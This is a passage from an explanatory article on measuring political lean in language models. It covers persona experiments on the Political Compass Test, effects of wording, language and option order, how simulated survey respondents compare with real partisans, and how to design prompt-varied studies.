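The researchers also used a fixed order when they tested images. They had ChatGPT produce a general, a left-wing and a right-wing image for each theme, uploaded the three in that order, and asked GPT-4 whether the first image was more like the second or the third. On average, the left-wing image scored about 24 percentage points higher for similarity. Position can't explain every score, because on military supremacy GPT-4 scored the right-wing image higher, by 85% to 20%, even though it came third. But if GPT-4 tends to favor the second image, that would raise the left-wing average. Uploading each set again with the last two images swapped would show by how much.

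## Do differences between personas survive varied wording, options and order?

In larger models, the differences between personas easily survive changes in wording, answer options and language. The 2023 ChatGPT study shuffled the statements but always asked for the Democrat's answer before the Republican's, so the order of the personas could have affected its result. Debevc and colleagues gave each persona hundreds of versions of the Political Compass Test (PCT) and compared the averages, but did not test question order. Later studies of simulated survey respondents give good reason to doubt that such personas resemble real partisans.

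### Three hundred versions of one test

The experiment covered eight open models, four from the Gemma 3 family (1 to 27 billion parameters) and four from the Qwen 3 family (4 to 32 billion). Each model took the test without a persona and as each of five personas: Libertarian-Left, Libertarian-Right, Authoritarian-Left, Authoritarian-Right and Centrist. Every prompt configuration combined one version of each feature below.

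| Feature of the prompt | Versions |
|---|---|
| Language | 14 |
| Introductory note | 6, including no note |
| Wording of the instruction | 5 |
| Question first or options first | 2 |
| Answer keys | 4 (capital letters, small letters, numbers from 1, numbers from 0) |
| Direction of the options and keys | 4 |
| Length of the persona description | 2 |
| Wording of the persona description | 5 for each length |

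These features allow 134,400 combinations for each persona. The team drew 300 of them per condition with Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the draws evenly over the versions of each feature, so each language came up about 21 times. The team also ran every model at three levels of numerical precision, because compressing a model to save memory might change its answers. The models completed 43,200 tests.

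### Where the variation comes from

Let $C$ be a model's score on one axis and $s$ the prompt configuration. Within one condition, the variance of the score splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(C)=\mathrm{E}_s\big[\mathrm{Var}(C\mid s)\big]+\mathrm{Var}_s\big(\mathrm{E}[C\mid s]\big)$$

The first part is the model's uncertainty when the prompt stays the same, and the second is the variation between prompts. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of agreeing with a statement under half of the prompts and a 60% chance under the other half. Counting agreement as 1 and disagreement as 0, the variance within a prompt is 0.24 and the variance between prompts is 0.01. At a temperature of zero, the same model always disagrees under the first half and always agrees under the second. The variance within a prompt falls to zero and the variance between prompts rises to 0.25, so the total stays at 0.25.

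Debevc and colleagues found much the same in the four largest models. Total variation stayed roughly flat as they changed the temperature, but at low temperatures more of it came from the prompt.

The team then split the variation between prompts into a share for each feature in the table and a remainder that no single feature explained. They did this separately for each persona, because a feature that moves two personas in opposite directions could otherwise seem to have no effect. They measured the effect of persona by the spread of the personas' average scores. With 5,400 configurations per model, even a tiny effect is statistically significant, so the size of each effect matters more than its significance.

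### How far apart the personas are

Gemma 3 12B averaged −2.73 on the economic axis by default. It moved to +6.94 with a laissez-faire persona, which favours free markets and little state interference, and to −7.42 with a Marxist one. The two personas are 14.4 points apart on a 20-point scale.

Language was one of the strongest of the other influences, typically shifting scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points (one standard deviation). If the languages' effects follow a bell curve, the most left-wing and most right-wing of the 14 languages would be about 1.7 to 2.7 points apart. Even 2.7 points is less than a fifth of the distance between the two personas, and changing the language usually didn't change how the personas were arranged on the compass.

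Putting the options before the question had a smaller effect than language, and numerical precision had the smallest effect. Scores also varied little between prompts for the most extreme personas in the two largest Gemma models, with a standard deviation as low as 0.49 points for the Marxist persona. As the logistic curve introduced earlier shows, a new wording has little effect on an answer whose probability is already close to 100%, so the small variation doesn't necessarily mean that the model holds to the role more firmly.

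The default score is much less robust than the persona difference. A language effect of 2.7 points is small compared with the 14.4-point gap between personas, but it is as large as the default score's distance from the centre. If this upper estimate applied to Gemma 3 12B, the model could score around −1.4 in one language and −4.1 in another.

Some features also affected the personas differently, so subtracting one persona's score from another's would not remove the effect of those features. Reminding the model that it was taking a political test moved most scores slightly towards the centre, but for the Authoritarian-Right persona the effect was sometimes negligible or in the opposite direction. In the larger models, a description of several sentences usually moved a persona further from the default position than a short label did, but this was not the case in models with fewer than 8 billion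 parameters. The size of the difference between personas therefore depends partly on how the researcher describes them, even when its direction does not.

### Which roles the models could follow

A persona's average score can hide contradictory answers, so the researchers also checked individual statements. The table shows how often the model's most likely answer was on the side the persona called for. The first figure in each cell is for economic statements and the second is for social ones. Agreeing counts toward each side on half the statements, so a model that ignored their content would score 50%.

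| Persona | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian-Left | 50% / 50% | 57% / 63% | 84% / 94% | 79% / 89% |
| Libertarian-Right | 50% / 50% | 53% / 56% | 85% / 70% | 76% / 68% |
| Authoritarian-Left | 50% / 50% | 58% / 48% | 89% / 53% | 83% / 46% |
| Authoritarian-Right | 50% / 50% | 50% / 53% | 77% / 81% | 67% / 75% |

The smallest model did not separate the personas at all. The wording of the persona description also had no statistically clear effect on either axis, because the model did not respond to the description's political content. An auditor who tested only sensitivity to the prompt could mistake this for robustness.

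Under the Authoritarian-Left persona, the seven larger models averaged 74% left-wing economic answers but only 48% authoritarian social answers. All seven still moved towards the authoritarian side, though most stopped near the middle. By default, they gave libertarian answers to about 63% of the social statements, and the persona lowered that share to 52%. Debevc and colleagues describe this as a failure to move most models in the requested social direction, which is true only if movement is measured from 50% rather than from the models' defaults.

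As the Authoritarian-Right persona, the seven models gave authoritarian answers to about 67% of the social statements, a larger share than as the Authoritarian-Left persona. Refusals can't explain the difference, because when the models wrote out their reasoning first, an automatic search flagged only 0.04% of the Authoritarian-Left replies to social statements as refusals.

Some of the written answers suggest that the test itself is partly responsible. In this role, Gemma 3 27B rejected a claim of racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality, and rejected "an eye for an eye" because society should rehabilitate offenders and address the causes of crime. The PCT counts both answers as libertarian, although a believer in a powerful socialist state could consistently give them. This fits the finding by Sakhawat and colleagues that the PCT's social axis hardly tracks attitudes to authority.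 But these are selected examples, and the combination may also be rare in the models' training text, or later training may have made it harder to produce.

### What the experiment did not vary

The team sent the model each statement in a separate prompt. This avoided question-order effects, but it means the experiment can't show whether the personas would stay as far apart in a running conversation or in a single prompt containing all 62 statements. The team translated the statements but never paraphrased them, and always offered the same four options, with no middle option or "don't know". The personas represented regions of the compass, so the results don't directly describe how a model plays a Democrat or a Republican.

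Evidence from a non-political questionnaire suggests that question order can affect personas' answers. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) describes a test in which Google's Gemini answered 36 questions from a media-use survey as 1,144 different personas. It answered three times in the survey's original order, to measure how much the results varied without reordering, and once in a separate random order for each persona. Average answers on five-point scales were 0.05 to 0.30 points higher in random order. These overall averages don't show whether the gaps between groups of personas changed.

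Question order may affect some personas more than others, in which case subtracting one persona's score from another's would not fully remove the effect. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), a study of how models' earlier answers influence their later ones, concludes that the influence differs between models, releases and system prompts. Researchers often put the persona in the system prompt, so earlier answers might influence a Democratic persona and a Republican one to different degrees.

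### A reversed scale in a small model

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* found that one change of format mattered more than the persona. The study used Phi-3-mini, a model with about 3.5 billion parameters, and 193 questions from the World Values Survey. The model answered each question 500 times as each persona, including a liberal and a conservative one, and the researchers reversed the answer scale in half of the runs. They then converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1.

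| Persona | Average, original order | Average, reversed order | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Conservative | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Liberal minus conservative | +0.04 | −0.01 | |

Reversing the scale shifted each persona's answers by several times the gap between the personas. The liberal persona gave slightly higher answers than the other persona in the original order, but lower ones in the reversed order.

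The averages cover questions on religion, trust, security and many other subjects, and a high number doesn't always mean the same thing politically. The two personas could therefore differ strongly on individual questions, with the differences canceling out in the averages. The table is good evidence of a large order effect, but it doesn't show that the model answered similarly in both roles.

The result may apply less to larger models, since the researchers suggest that such strong order effects may come from using a small one. Rupprecht and colleagues also found that reversing the options affected larger models less, and that the smallest Gemma model could not separate personas at all. A shift of 0.20 would make a study of personas that are 0.04 apart unreliable, but it would leave most of the gap intact in a model that moves from one end of the scale to the other when its role changes.

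### Do the personas resemble real people?

A difference between personas can persist through every change of format and still exaggerate how real partisans differ. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, compared simulated partisans with real ones in three American surveys. For each real respondent, they wrote a persona with the same age, gender, race, education, party and ideology, and asked the model the same questions. The table gives the results for a survey on five issues, including climate policy and taxes. Each figure is a multiple of the value for real respondents, so 1 would be a perfect match.

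| Measure | Qwen 3.8 27B | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Spread of answers within a party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Share of variation explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |

The third row follows from the first two. Suppose the variance among real people is 10 between parties and 90 within them, so party explains 10% of the variation. Multiplying the gap between parties by 2.23 raises the variance between them to about 50, because variance grows with the square of the distance. Multiplying the spread within parties by 0.41 lowers that variance to about 15. Party then explains 50/65, or about 77%, of the variation, so a simulated person's party nearly determines their answer.

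Across all three surveys, the simulated party gap was 1.4 to 2.2 times the real one. Bang and colleagues also told the models that real people often hold mixed views and don't follow a single party line. This narrowed the gap to between 1.3 and 1.7 times the real one, but it made simulated members of the same party even more alike.

Their study rephrased the 14 questions of one survey without changing the meaning, and every type of persona answered less consistently. Another test added short news-style passages that presented a subject such as crime or health care in a particular light. Real people's views on the subject shifted by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, while Qwen's personas shifted by 0.64 and Gemma's by 0.45. These personas therefore exaggerated the effect of the presentation as well as the effect of party.

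The researchers report no test of option order or question order. GPT-6.1 Sol answered all of a persona's questions in one prompt, whereas the two open models gave a separate set of probabilities for each question. GPT-6.1 Sol had the largest party gap, and some of that gap may come from earlier answers making later ones more likely to favour the same side.

Suchecki and Florès (2026) made a similar comparison without party labels in *Answering the persona, not the person*. They described 14,000 European Social Survey respondents, 500 from each of 28 countries, to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, using 31 of each person's own answers about their circumstances and values, and had the models answer 15 attitude questions as that person. The models' answers correlated at 0.28 and 0.26 with the real person's answers, but at 0.59 and 0.55 with the typical answer for someone with that profile. Real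 people's answers correlated at 0.44 with that typical answer, so the simulated people were more typical than the real ones.

The models seem to rely heavily on whichever part of the description most resembles the question. When the question was whether the government should reduce income differences, one line about how much the person valued equal treatment accounted for 67% of what the profile could predict in GPT-5-mini's answers. Among real people, that line accounted for 14%, less than their country did. The word "Republican" in a persona may strongly affect answers to a party-political question for the same reason, though this study did not test party labels.

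The simulated Europeans also differed from the real ones in ways that a comparison between personas could miss. With both models, the simulated people were on average more supportive of redistribution (by nearly half a standard deviation), more willing to admit immigrants of a different ethnic group, and less inclined to say that children should learn obedience. These shifts could reflect the model's own lean affecting every role, or a tendency to give socially approved answers.

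Suchecki and Florès kept the answer options and the persona's attributes in the same order throughout, and always placed the values just before the question. Some of the shift and some of the reliance on values could therefore come from the layout. They used only English, and asked each question in a separate prompt, so question order can't have contributed.

Shuffling the options does not necessarily make personas more realistic. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), personas played by a GPT-6 model answered survey questions about environmental policy and low birth rates, first with the options in their original order and then in random order. Across seven questions, the personas differed from the real population by an average of 31 percentage points in the original order and 33 in random order. The order of the options can't explain errors like the one on a question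 about housing, where 98.8% of the personas put dedicated housing supply among their top two choices, compared with 33.7% of people.

### Following a role is not the same as having a lean

Suppose three models all score −7 on the economic axis as a Marxist and +7 as a supporter of free markets, but by default they score −5, 0 and +4. The persona difference is 14 points for each model, because the default score isn't used to calculate it. The difference shows that all three models can follow the two roles, but it doesn't measure which way they lean by default.

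Checking which persona the default answers are closer to uses the default score again, but the result also depends on how the model plays each role. Gemma 3 12B's default score of −2.73 is 4.7 points from its Marxist persona and 9.7 from its laissez-faire one. If the model had scored −9 as the Marxist and +2 as the laissez-faire persona, the same default score would be closer to the laissez-faire one. Since models exaggerate partisan roles, and may exaggerate one side more than the other, these distances are weak evidence of where the default answers stand relative to real voters.

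A default score close to a centrist persona's can mislead in the same way. Debevc and colleagues found that the default and centrist scores were fairly close, and suggest that models treat their default position as centrist. But, as described earlier, Gemma 3 27B still mostly chose the left and libertarian sides when told to be a centrist. Default answers close to this persona's are therefore close to the model's idea of a centrist, which is left of the test's centre.

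The personas provide some indirect evidence about the default answers. A score of +6.94 in the laissez-faire role shows that Gemma 3 12B responds to the content of the statements and that the questionnaire doesn't force every answer to the left. Its default score may instead be left-wing because the model leans left when no one assigns it a role, or because something in the prompt, such as the impression that an academic is asking, affects only its default answers.

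## How can a study separate political lean from question effects?

A model's answers in a single run of a questionnaire reflect both its political lean and the effects of the prompt. A study that varies the prompt can measure many of those effects and average some of them out.

### Choosing the claim and writing the questions

The design depends on the claim. A study claiming that a model's default answers lean left on the Political Compass Test's economic axis needs default answers to many versions of the questions. A study claiming that those answers are closer to Democratic voters' views than to Republican voters' also needs survey data from real voters, because models exaggerate partisan views when they play those voters. To show that two personas differ, a study has to give both the same versions, so that any question effect they share cancels out.

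Researchers should decide which claim to test, which prompts to use and how to score the answers before they see any. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) cites a re-analysis of studies that used language models to label text. It found that choosing the model and prompt to get a desired result could have reversed the direction of 68% of the statistically significant effects.

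Each item needs several wordings, half of them reversed so that agreement counts towards the other side. The original PCT statements aren't balanced this way, since Törnberg and Schimmel coded agreement as right-wing on 36 of them and as left-wing on 20. A few versions with typos are a useful control, as in the study by Tjuatja and colleagues. If typos move the score as much as new wordings do, the model is probably reacting to more than the meaning of the words.

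All the wordings must ask for the same thing in the same format. In Messing's example, a multiple-choice knowledge test, four versions of the prompt produced accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. A fifth version left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies broke off before reaching an answer. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the variance in the overall score from 2.7% to 70%. Messing excluded that version because it tested whether the model guessed the format.

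### Running the questionnaire

Every wording should appear equally often with each arrangement of the answer options. Each persona should have its own session. If several personas share a prompt, each should come first equally often.

For its main measurement, a study can ask each question in a new session. It can then add a second condition in which other political questions come first, in varied number and order. *Political Plasticity* (2026) used between one and nine example questions, and repeated the test with questions rewritten so that "yes" was the more conservative answer.

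*QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) describes free software that automates much of this. It can reverse the answer options, shuffle and paraphrase the questions, and present them separately, in a running conversation or all in one prompt. The researchers used it to simulate 7,530 respondents to an American election survey, who rated their feelings towards various groups from 0 to 100. When Llama 3.3 70B received all 16 questions in one prompt rather than separately, the spread of answers within groups of respondents was about 8% closer to the real spread, and computing time fell from about 3.4 hours to 1.6.

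Kreutner and colleagues recommend using a single prompt by default for surveys with long persona descriptions. This suits simulations of people who answered the whole questionnaire, but not a study of a chatbot's default lean.

The study should also vary who seems to be asking. On 30 strongly partisan questions, Törnberg and Schimmel measured how far the models' answers were from Democrats' answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance hardly changed when the asker was a student doing homework (−0.008), and rose slightly for a retiree (+0.032) or an "ordinary American" (+0.035). It rose by 0.47 for a conservative Republican. A few nonpartisan askers are enough to check the result from the plain prompt. The study should report results for partisan askers in a separate column, because those results measure how much the model adapts to its user.

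Finally, a study should let the chatbot answer some questions in its own words, as Macmillan-Scott and colleagues did. A judge, usually another language model, then has to rate these answers, and judges disagree. In Messing's analysis of safety ratings of chatbot replies, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average rating, while the wording of the judge's instructions accounted for less than 0.5%. These figures may differ for political answers, but a study should use several judges and compare their ratings with those of human readers.

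### Why more wordings beat more repetitions

Suppose a researcher can afford 100 runs of a questionnaire. With $W$ wordings and $n$ repetitions of each, the variance of the average score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar x)=\frac{\sigma_w^2}{W}+\frac{\sigma_s^2}{Wn}$$

Here $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance between wordings and $\sigma_s^2$ is the sampling variance, the random variation between repetitions of the same wording. Extra repetitions shrink only the second term. The table uses assumed standard deviations of 1 point on the compass between wordings and 0.5 points between repetitions.

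| Design | Runs | Variance of the average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 100 repetitions | 100 | 1 + 0.0025 = 1.0025 | 1.00 |
| 20 wordings, 1 repetition | 20 | 0.05 + 0.0125 = 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| 20 wordings, 5 repetitions | 100 | 0.05 + 0.0025 = 0.0525 | 0.23 |
| 100 wordings, 1 repetition | 100 | 0.01 + 0.0025 = 0.0125 | 0.11 |

Asking 20 wordings five times each gives a standard error less than a quarter of that from asking one wording 100 times. Asking each of the 20 wordings only once still gives a much smaller standard error than asking one wording 100 times, and it takes a fifth as many answers.

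Repeating one wording also hides the error, because the standard error calculated from the 100 scores would be only 0.05. Messing found the same problem in data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better. Messing had language models judge the answers instead, and calculated 95% confidence intervals from one judge and one prompt. With 2,000 comparisons, only 78% of the intervals contained the average over all the judges and prompts. Collecting more data made this worse, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value.

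Repetition is still worthwhile because a new wording takes time to write and check, while another run costs little. If a wording costs $c_w$ and a run costs $c_r$, the best number of repetitions for a fixed budget is

$$n^*=\frac{\sigma_s}{\sigma_w}\sqrt{\frac{c_w}{c_r}}$$

If a wording takes as many resources as 100 runs, the numbers above give five repetitions. *Introducing HALC* (2025) also found five to be enough for stable results when two Mistral models sorted comments into categories. Some tasks need more. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), differences between repeated samples accounted for 10% to 34% of the variance, so a researcher who runs each prompt only once could easily mistake chance for an effect of the prompt. But Törnberg and Schimmel got the same letter in all four repetitions for most of their questions.

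The formula assumes that the wordings are independent draws from all the reasonable ways of asking. If one person writes all 20 in the same academic style, the wordings may share a bias that averaging can't remove. A lead-in affects all 62 statements, so its effect doesn't shrink as the questionnaire gets longer, while the effects of rewording individual statements partly cancel out. Combining five lead-ins with four versions of each statement makes 20 prompts, but the variance due to the lead-in is divided only by five.

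Messing therefore recommends a small pilot study to find out where the variation comes from. Most of it may come from differences between questions, which accounted for about 80% of the variance in the overall score on the knowledge test. In that case, adding questions would strengthen a general claim about the model more than adding new wordings of the same questions.

### Testing every combination or a sample

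A fully crossed design tests every combination of the features being varied. It can show, for example, whether reversing the answer options matters only in one language. But each added feature multiplies the number of combinations. Crossing the eight features that Debevc and colleagues varied would have required about 8.3 million answers for each persona on each model, compared with 18,600 for the 300 configurations they sampled.

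They chose the 300 by Latin hypercube sampling. For example, four wordings, four option arrangements and four question orders make 64 combinations. A Latin hypercube can pick four of them so that each wording, arrangement and order appears exactly once. With more draws, the average effect of each feature is fairly easy to estimate, even though most combinations never occur.

The drawback is that some interactions become impossible to identify. If the run with wording 1, arrangement 2 and order 3 gives an unusually right-wing score, the cause could be any one of the three or only their combination. In the study by Debevc and colleagues, 14 languages and four option arrangements make 56 pairs, with about five draws each. Adding the five instruction wordings makes 280 combinations, with about one draw each. Debevc and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to averages and the effects of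 single features, and suggest follow-up tests of the largest interactions.

Testing every combination of question features often adds little precision. In Messing's safety example, using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the projected standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Testing every combination of five prompts and three judges eight times cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. A reasonable compromise is to test all combinations of the few features that could overturn the claim, such as persona, reversed statements and option order, and to sample the rest.

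The results should include the spread over configurations as well as the mean. If the average is −2, the lean is consistent when 95% of configurations score between −3 and −1, but it depends on the configuration when they range from −7 to +3. Researchers can also report the share of configurations on each side of zero, which is easy to understand. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) presents a method that estimates the whole distribution over hundreds of prompts with only as much testing as two to four prompts would normally need. Its tests used standard benchmarks, so researchers would need to check that it works for political questionnaires.

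### Putting people's answers in the prompt

*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (Haller, Vamvas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called Questionnaire Modeling. The researchers give the model a real person's answers to 60 political questions and have it predict that person's next answer, instead of asking for its own opinion. The answers came from 192 members of the Swiss parliament who had filled in the Smartvote questionnaire. The model predicted responses to seven statements, including "Someone who is not guilty has nothing to fear from state security measures."

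Each member's answers shift the model's prediction towards that member's politics, but these shifts should balance out when averaged over the whole parliament. The bias on a statement is the model's average probability of "yes" minus the share of members who said "yes". If the average probability is 60% and the share is 45%, the bias is +15 percentage points.

To test stability, Haller and colleagues wrote 50 paraphrases of each target statement. The table shows the standard deviation of the bias across paraphrases, in percentage points, for models with instruction training. In the middle column, the 60 earlier answers were random.

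| Model | No earlier answers | Random answers | Real answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.3 | 16.5 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7 | 17.4 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.1 | 19.9 | 11.5 |
| OLMo 7B | 37.4 | 11.6 | 11.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 25.2 | 21.5 | 21.7 |

Giving the models earlier answers made all five more stable, but for three of them random answers worked nearly as well as real ones. Those three seem to have learned mainly that they should reply "yes" or "no". Only the two largest Llama models gained much from the answers being real. Stable answers can also be uninformative. The base version of OLMo had the lowest figure in the study, 1.9 points, but it answered "no" every time.

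The method also measures bias in a model's predictions rather than its default lean. A model that predicted every member's answers perfectly would show no bias, however left-wing its own default answers were. Llama 3.1 405B predicted 88.8% of the answers correctly and had an average bias of only 5 points in either direction. Only GPT-3.5's errors were mostly in one political direction, which was liberal. Haller and colleagues accept that a model with a low score could still be biased when it isn't given the earlier answers, and argue that bias always depends on context.

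Question order remains a problem too. The answer just before the target question strongly influenced the prediction, and the main test kept the questions in their original order, so that answer always came from the same question. Questionnaire Modeling is therefore better suited to studying how a model represents a known population than to replacing a test of the model's default answers.

### A questionnaire based on political science

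The other alternative keeps the direct questions but replaces the PCT. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) point out that the PCT's makers have published little about how they developed or tested it, and that some of its statements are loaded or irrelevant, such as the one on astrology. Faulborn and colleagues instead took political items from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades, and divided them into economic and cultural ones. They use a standard definition of ideology as a stable set of connected ideas, so they don't count a model as biased if it agrees with both sides.

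Their score reflects that rule. For the left-wing statements, they subtract the share of answers that disagree from the share that agree, which gives $B_L$. They do the same for the right-wing statements to get $B_R$. The overall score is

$$\frac{B_R-B_L}{2}$$

and runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). A model that agrees with everything has $B_L=B_R=1$ and scores zero, even if the questionnaire has more statements from one side.

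Faulborn and colleagues gave 11 models 89 statements from the PCT and the survey. Each statement had three versions (original, paraphrased and politically opposite), and each version was presented three times with each of ten lead-ins, which produced 88,110 answers. No model was clearly on the right. The base models were close to zero, while most instruction-trained ones leaned left, and GPT-4 was near the centre. GPT-3.5 scored further left on the PCT than on the survey items. The two instruments put roughly 86% of pairs of models in the same order on economic questions and 80% on cultural questions (rank correlations of 0.71 and 0.60).

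Better questionnaire items did not remove the wording effects. The base version of Llama 2 7B looked moderately left-wing with the prompt "Give your opinion on the provided statement" and strongly right-wing with "Please respond to the provided statement". Some prompts asked a different question, such as whether the statement was true, so paraphrasing doesn't account for all of the spread in results.

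The reversed statements are not exact opposites of the originals. The original version of one item praises a strong leader who doesn't have to bother with parliament or elections. The reversed version calls it "crucial" to have a democratic leader who works with parliament and answers to the people. Someone could reject the original without thinking that having such a democratic leader is crucial.

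Most answers were free text, which made them harder to score. A ready-made program for detecting stances performed poorly, so the team trained it further on 1,320 answers that one of them had labelled by hand. It then matched human labels well (an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect), but only after the team discarded the third of the answers with the lowest confidence scores. If those were often the balanced or hesitant ones, the remaining answers would make the tested models seem to take clear positions more often than they do. These models are also old now, so the method is more useful today than the individual scores.

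### Does an average over many prompts describe any real use?

If a model scores −4 with half of the prompts and +2 with the other half, its average is −1, a score it never gets with any prompt. Nor does any user see an average of the replies to 300 versions of a question in 14 languages. *IssueBench* (2025) argues more broadly that political questionnaires bear little resemblance to what people ask chatbots.

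A study can partly address this by publishing the spread of its scores, which would show the two groups in this example. Törnberg and Schimmel go further and want audits to report a profile of responses to different kinds of user instead of a single position.

Whether to average results across prompts also depends on the purpose of the test. *State of What Art?* (2024) distinguishes between two purposes. Developers who will build one fixed prompt into a product need to know how well the model does with the best prompt, while the average over paraphrases is more informative for those who want to describe a model's general performance. Political lean has no best prompt, but a similar distinction applies. A newspaper that runs a chatbot with one set of instructions should test those instructions. A claim that a model leans left in general needs evidence from many prompts, because a result from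 one prompt might be peculiar to it.

A model's average score depends on how much weight each prompt gets. If a model scores −1 in English and −4 in Slovenian, equal weights give −2.5. If 90% of its users write in English and the rest in Slovenian, weighting by use gives −1.3. Equal weights are reasonable for measuring how much language matters, but a claim about what users encounter needs weights based on real use.

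Real conversations cover political subjects unevenly, which limits their use as a source of such prompts. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, searched public chat logs for prompts on six disputed subjects and found 324 about artificial intelligence but only four about the conflict between Iran and the United States and Israel. On immigration and artificial intelligence, about four in five of the one-sided prompts came from the same side. Chalkidis therefore compared artificial prompts that put a subject into a fixed template, such as "What is your opinion on [X]?", with ones that a language model wrote from real examples. Human judges found the model-written prompts about as realistic as real ones, and the templated prompts less realistic.

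Templated prompts and more realistic prompts gave systematically different results for the same chatbot, most visibly when the user was supposed to be neutral. The templated prompts made the chatbot seem to lean further towards whatever the inserted text suggested. More realistic prompts can bring a test closer to ordinary use, but researchers still have to vary the wording and report how much the results change.
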